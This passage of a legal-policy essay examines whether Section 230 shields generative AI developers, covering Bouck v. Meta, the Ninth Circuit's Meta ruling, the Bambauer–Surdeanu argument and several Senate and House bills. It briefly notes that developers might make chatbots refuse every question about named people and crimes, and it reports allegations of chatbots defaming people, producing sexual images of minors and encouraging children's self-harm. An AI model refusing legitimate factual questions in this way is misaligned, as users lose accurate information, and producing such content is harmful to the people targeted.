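By August 2026, no court had squarely decided whether Section 230 protects generative AI output. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that month called the question "an issue of first impression." The closest decision came in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by investors who had lost money in a stock fraud advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that takes an advertiser's message and generates more text and images to promote it.

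Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his reasoning. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompts, but reasoned that the language "is still the creation of Meta." The same day, he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because the plaintiffs there complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads.

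*Bouck* resembles Bambauer's third case, since the user supplied the lie and the program elaborated on it. Seeborg answered that the prompt does not excuse the company for what its program adds. His answer goes against the argument Miers preferred in 2023 and supports the view that a developer can lose protection for invented details even when the user supplied the basic accusation.

The decision's effect on restatements is less clear. Under one reading suggested on Eric Goldman's blog, Section 230 would cover only material that the model repeats verbatim, and not anything new. That would rule out Bambauer's second case if "new" includes new wording, but not if it means new substance. Seeborg did not have to choose between these meanings because the investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements.

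Seeborg also rejected Meta's defense that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. He said Meta could not claim ignorance after choosing to give the job to a program. Goldman found this reasoning superficial because he thought Seeborg had skipped the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. But together with *Starbuck*, the ruling suggests that judges will not readily let a company avoid fault by saying a machine did the work.

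*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. Seeborg had to take the investors' allegations as true, and his decision does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. In June he dismissed the case. The investors had overcome Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped write the false statements, but this made it a securities fraud case, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law.

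A pending suit against xAI may produce a clearer answer. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that three teenagers allege the company's Grok chatbot turned photos of them into sexual images. The case again involves both a user's request and a program's output, this time from a chatbot.

### What an early loss now costs

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for companies to recover from an early defeat on Section 230. The opinion, which FindLaw published as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, arose from thousands of suits accusing Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. A trial judge had let many of the claims proceed despite Section 230, and Meta appealed immediately.

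A party in federal court normally cannot appeal until the case is over. A narrow exception covers rulings that conclusively settle an important issue, separate from the merits, that a later appeal could not effectively correct. Meta argued that Section 230 gives companies immunity from suit, a right not to face a lawsuit at all, which they lose for good if a trial goes ahead. A defense to liability, by contrast, only prevents a company from losing the case, and an appeals court can still enforce it after a trial.

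The judges held that Section 230 is a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit. Meta had pointed to the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought," but the court read them as only overriding inconsistent state law. It noted that Congress had been explicit when it wanted to spare defendants from trial, as in an antitrust law that grants a right not to bear "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." In earlier opinions, the Ninth Circuit had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but it had never decided the question. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion as the judges in 2016.

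Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, and they can allow an early appeal, although the judge in this litigation had refused to let Meta appeal an earlier ruling. Critics of the decision think it removes much of the law's value. EFF, a digital rights group, called the result absurd. Mike Masnick argues in *Section 230 stories* (Masnick and Beadon, 2026) that the true benefit of Section 230 was to end bad cases as early as possible.

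Bambauer and Surdeanu worried in 2023 about what legal uncertainty would cost developers, and the ruling adds to that cost. It matters little for hallucinations, where they thought the defense would probably fail anyway, but more for restatements. Their approach depends on where an accusation came from, which is a question of fact. If Pickett plausibly alleges that nobody had accused her before, a judge will usually have to accept this at the start of the case, even if the developer believes that a blogger said it first. The developer may then have to go through discovery to prove that the blogger did. If the judge wrongly rejects the defense, the company generally cannot appeal until the case ends, and by then it may have settled to avoid the expense.

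The ruling may also delay an answer to the underlying question. A plaintiff whose entire case is dismissed under Section 230 can appeal immediately because the case is over, but a developer who loses the same argument has to keep litigating. The Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, and the Tenth Circuit will therefore tend to hear appeals first from cases that developers won. *Starbuck* and *Wolf River* are in state courts, which have their own rules on when a party can appeal.

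## Whether AI developers should be immune

Bambauer and Surdeanu argue that Section 230 does cover ChatGPT and, separately, that it should. A judge could agree that the statute protects a chatbot that rewords a blogger's accusation and still want Congress to change the law.

They argue for immunity because Congress passed Section 230 to encourage interactive technology, and they want developers to work "without fear of ruinous legal liability." They think liability does little to prevent errors, which they see as inevitable, and they thought ChatGPT's false statements did little damage in 2023 because few people believed them. They wanted protection for the technology "particularly in its early development," which suggests that the case for protection weakens as the technology matures.

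Bambauer and Surdeanu make their argument about unavoidable errors while discussing hallucinations, where they conclude that Section 230 probably does not apply. If the argument is right, developers most need immunity in the case where the statute probably does not provide it. Yet Bambauer and Surdeanu do not ask Congress to extend immunity to hallucinations. They may mean only that the protection they find in existing law is worth keeping.

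### Whether liability reduces errors

Bambauer and Surdeanu call tort liability for hallucinations "virtually useless from a deterrence perspective." A chatbot that makes any errors will eventually produce a false statement about somebody, and they say that using defamation law to stop this is like commanding the tides.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day about named people, and one in a million contains a false and damaging accusation. That makes 10 false accusations a day on average, or 3,650 a year. If the developer cut the error rate by 90%, the chatbot would still make about one a day, and the chance of a week without any would be roughly one in 1,100. Bambauer and Surdeanu are right that the errors would continue, but there would be 3,285 fewer each year.

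Liability can give the developer a reason to pay for that improvement. If accusations cost the company $5,000 each on average, including those whose victims never find out or never sue, the lower rate saves it about $16.4 million a year, and any fix that costs less is worth making. An immune company would save nothing in damages, though it might make the fix anyway to keep its customers.

The example assumes that developers know how to lower the rate. Bambauer and Surdeanu noted that GPT-4 hallucinated less than earlier versions, so some improvement was possible even then. A more serious problem is that the cheapest way for a developer to avoid lawsuits may be to program its chatbot to refuse every question about a named person and a crime. That would also keep users from getting accurate answers about politicians with real convictions.

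Defamation law also requires fault, so a developer that took reasonable care should not have to pay for the errors that remain. But juries make mistakes, and even a successful defense is expensive. Bambauer and Surdeanu write in a related footnote that, without Section 230, platforms would have to choose between potentially ruinous liability and costly screening that would still miss things. This is a better argument for immunity than the claim that liability cannot deter.

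### How the other premises have aged

In 2023, Bambauer and Surdeanu could write that few people took ChatGPT seriously, given its reputation as "a hallucination engine." They urged developers to keep stressing that their software was not designed for accuracy. But widespread disbelief makes immunity less necessary, since immunity matters most when people believe the software's answers. OpenAI defeated Mark Walters's lawsuit without immunity, partly because a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact.

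People now believe some AI-generated answers enough to act on them, as Wolf River Electric's customers reportedly did when they canceled contracts. Google puts such answers in its search results, where people go to look up facts, so a warning about mistakes is probably less effective there than it was in an experimental chatbot.

The essay's low estimate of the risk also covers only defamation. Section 230 can block many other kinds of claim, so anyone arguing for immunity on policy grounds has to consider other injuries too. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved in April 2026, would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm themselves. Sen. Hawley's office said in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents of children who had died or hurt themselves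 "at the direction of AI chatbots" watched the vote. That is a sponsor's description of contested events, but the 2023 argument did not address harms of this kind.

The generative AI industry got through its first years without any court squarely holding that Section 230 protected a chatbot's output. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that removing the protection could "stop the next digital revolution before it starts." The industry's growth since then is some evidence that it did not need guaranteed immunity, but that evidence is not conclusive. Developers have lost few cases on other grounds, and the possibility of a Section 230 defense may have discouraged some plaintiffs.

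*Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the internet's history. Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told senators that only 7% of Americans had internet access in 1996, when Congress shielded an industry whose future it could not foresee. By the time the harms were clear, the law had become almost impossible to change. Carson would prefer rules that tighten as AI becomes more capable, such as mandatory liability insurance priced according to a system's risk.

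This is a strong reply to an argument based on the technology's early stage of development, because an immunity granted to meet a temporary need can become permanent. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the immunity an expiry date. Bambauer and Surdeanu do not suggest one, even though their reasoning supports it.

### Bambauer's earlier defense of Section 230

Much of the policy argument comes from articles that Bambauer wrote about social media. In *How Section 230 reform endangers internet free speech*, published by Brookings in July 2020, he pointed out that the big platforms handle too much material for people to review, so they have to rely on algorithms, which miss some harmful posts and remove some lawful ones. If the law punishes platforms for leaving harmful posts up, they will remove more lawful ones to be safe. He concluded that "even well-intended proposals" to change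 the immunity deserved skepticism.

The same worry applies to chatbots, but less strongly. A developer that stops its chatbot from accusing Joan Pickett of embezzlement doesn't silence anyone who wanted to speak, as a platform does when it deletes a lawful post. Readers may still lose true information if the filter is too broad.

Six months later, in Brookings' *What does the day after Section 230 reform look like?*, Bambauer predicted that repeal would bring a wave of expensive lawsuits and inconsistent rulings. Large platforms could absorb the cost, but start-ups might not survive it. In the long run, he expected the First Amendment to protect most of the choices platforms make about content, so what people could read online would change little.

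The concern for small firms applies to generative AI too. Google can afford a team of defamation lawyers, but a small company that builds a legal or medical chatbot on somebody else's model probably cannot, and one large judgment could put it out of business. However, this is an argument for helping small firms, and Section 230 gives Google the same protection.

Bambauer also noted in 2021 that, because of Section 230, courts had not had to decide whether a site like Twitter is more like a newspaper or a bookstore. He listed having to decide this among the disruptions that repeal would cause. Carson sees the lack of such decisions as a drawback of immunity, because judges never developed rules for platforms that do real harm. Judges have already begun to work out such rules for chatbots in the defamation suits, where developers have not relied on Section 230.

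In October 2020, Bambauer defended a definition of "information content provider" that is awkward for his later position. His Brookings article *Trump's Section 230 reform is repudiation in disguise* opposed a Justice Department plan to widen the definition to include anyone who funded, solicited or commented on someone else's material. He called the existing definition intuitive because it covers "the author or speaker of the material at issue," and added that a platform becomes a provider if it takes part in creating the material, for example when an employee writes some of it. By that standard, a developer whose program writes all of the material looks very much like a provider. The 2023 essay's answer is that a reworded accusation contains no new meaning, which is a subtler test than the one he defended in 2020.

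### His proposals for software liability

In December 2023, Bambauer took a position on insecure software that seems almost the opposite of his position on chatbots. In *Shields Up For Software*, Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023) supported a new federal law that would make developers liable for careless security. They wrote that software had largely escaped tort law until then because of fears that liability would cripple innovation. Earlier that year, Bambauer had given a similar reason for protecting ChatGPT. He also served on a White House working group on software liability in 2023 and 2024.

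Under the proposal, developers would have to take reasonable care, with two fixed rules to make the outcome more predictable. A developer that followed a listed best practice would be immune for that aspect of its program. One that used a listed worst practice, such as building in an administrator password that nobody can change, would be automatically liable. A federal agency would update both lists every year. The government would subsidize the transition, and small firms might get a cap on damages.

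Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, start from the same fact as "Authorbots," that no software is free of bugs, but here it leads them to ask "How good is good enough?" They would not hold a company liable for a hack that happens even though it did everything right. They accept that a standard of reasonable care is uncertain, and that some developers will do too much and others too little. They propose defining the standard better and adding safe harbors.

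The two positions are partly consistent. Software engineers agree that an unchangeable password is indefensible, but in early 2023 there was no comparable agreement about which ways of building a chatbot were indefensible. Too much caution about speech also suppresses true statements, whereas it does little harm with passwords. And the software industry was decades old, while ChatGPT had been public for only a few months.

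Bambauer and Teplinsky wanted Congress to create the new liability. In "Authorbots," Bambauer and Surdeanu objected to courts creating it themselves, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Lemmon v. Snap* when it let a negligent design claim proceed despite Section 230. The case concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was traveling, and three people allegedly died while using it at high speed. Bambauer and Surdeanu warned that such claims, "if generally allowed to bypass Section 230, would eviscerate the statute's immunities."

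The claim that liability is virtually useless wherever errors are inevitable does not fit with the software proposal, because it would defeat that proposal too. The later articles have the better argument, because their test is whether a developer took sensible precautions, and they do not treat every remaining bug as proof that the law has failed.

They also suggest a compromise for chatbots. Section 230 protects companies whether or not they are careful, while the software proposal makes a company earn its immunity. A similar law for AI might protect developers that test for false accusations and correct the ones they learn about, but not those that ignore repeated warnings, as Robby Starbuck says Google did. Bambauer is not on record as proposing this, though it resembles the new immunity that Jess Miers now favors.

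Such a law would still have to deal with ruinous damages, the main concern in the essay. In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) notes that most American proposals focus on defining the standard of care, and asks what happens after a developer has breached it. The cap that Bambauer and Teplinsky suggested for small firms is one answer. Unlike full immunity, it would let victims get some compensation from the developer.

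Bambauer's more recent writing confirms that he does not oppose all regulation of AI. In the University of Florida's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (July 2026), he and Thinh Nguyen criticized a bill to require "kill switches" in AI systems and argued that regulation should focus on "rigorous testing, security by design, and resilience." This position is much closer to the one in the software articles than to a general immunity, but it does not settle who should pay when a chatbot defames someone.

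### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023). The bill would deny an online service Section 230 immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It would keep only the separate protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

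The bill defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. The table shows how the bill would apply to Bambauer and Surdeanu's four cases.

| Source of the accusation | Developer's protection now, on their reading | Under the 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| None (a hallucination) | Probably none | None |
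| Training data, reworded | Probably protected | None |
| Training data, nearly word for word | Probably protected | None |
| The user's leading question | Unclear | None |

The bill would matter most when the chatbot repeats a blogger's sentence exactly. A conventional search engine that displayed the sentence would keep its immunity but a chatbot would not, although both would have done Pickett the same harm.

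Critics thought the bill reached much further than chatbots. Digital Scholarship reproduces a complaint that it "strips 230 from any company that offers AI in its products." That overstates the bill, whose effect depends on the conduct behind a particular claim, not on what else the company sells. But the wording is still very broad, and a forum that used a language model to translate Smith's lie about the dentist might lose its protection even if the translation was accurate. Bambauer appears not to have commented on the bill, but his reasoning about restatements would count against that result, as would his 2020 objection to widening the definition of a content provider.

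The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and GovInfo lists no later action. In December 2023, Hawley tried to pass it without a vote by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and Chamber of Progress wrote to Senate leaders opposing the bill. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

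Some people read the bill as an admission that developers already had immunity. Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* asks why the senators would otherwise need the bill, and concludes that they seem to agree with Miers more than with Section 230's drafters. The bill's title, which includes the words "waive immunity," supports this reading. So does a statement from Sen. Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, which said that the bill "strips immunity from AI companies."

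But legislators often write a bill to settle a doubt, and the Benton Institute's *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* describes this one as a clarification. Carson thinks the statute plainly excludes a model's output, yet he still wants Congress to say so before courts extend the immunity as they did after *Zeran*. Public Knowledge, which generally defends Section 230, wants a clarification too. The opinion of two senators in 2023 is also very weak evidence of what Congress enacted in 1996, so the bill gives Bambauer hardly any support.

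### Later bills

The closest successor is the Deepfake Liability Act, introduced in the House on December 1, 2025. It would mainly require platforms to respond to complaints about cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes to keep their immunity. According to Rep. Auchincloss's office (2025), it would also amend the definition of an information content provider "to clarify that AI-generated content is not covered." If the wording works as the sponsor intends, developers would lose the defense for reworded and copied accusations, as they would have under the 2023 bill. Congress Docket's *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) lists no action since the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

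Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, have taken a different approach with the AI LEAD Act. The bill would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Plaintiffs would challenge the product's design, much as the families did in *Lemmon*. Bambauer and Surdeanu feared that this kind of claim would make Section 230 ineffective, but they objected to courts working around the statute, which Congress is free to change.

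Other lawmakers want to repeal Section 230 entirely. Ten senators from both parties, including Hawley, Blumenthal and Durbin, sponsored the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in December 2025. Sen. Durbin's office says in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) that the bill would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Public Knowledge's *How do the Section 230 reform proposals rate* says that repeal bills like this one are meant to push Congress into passing other online safety laws. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
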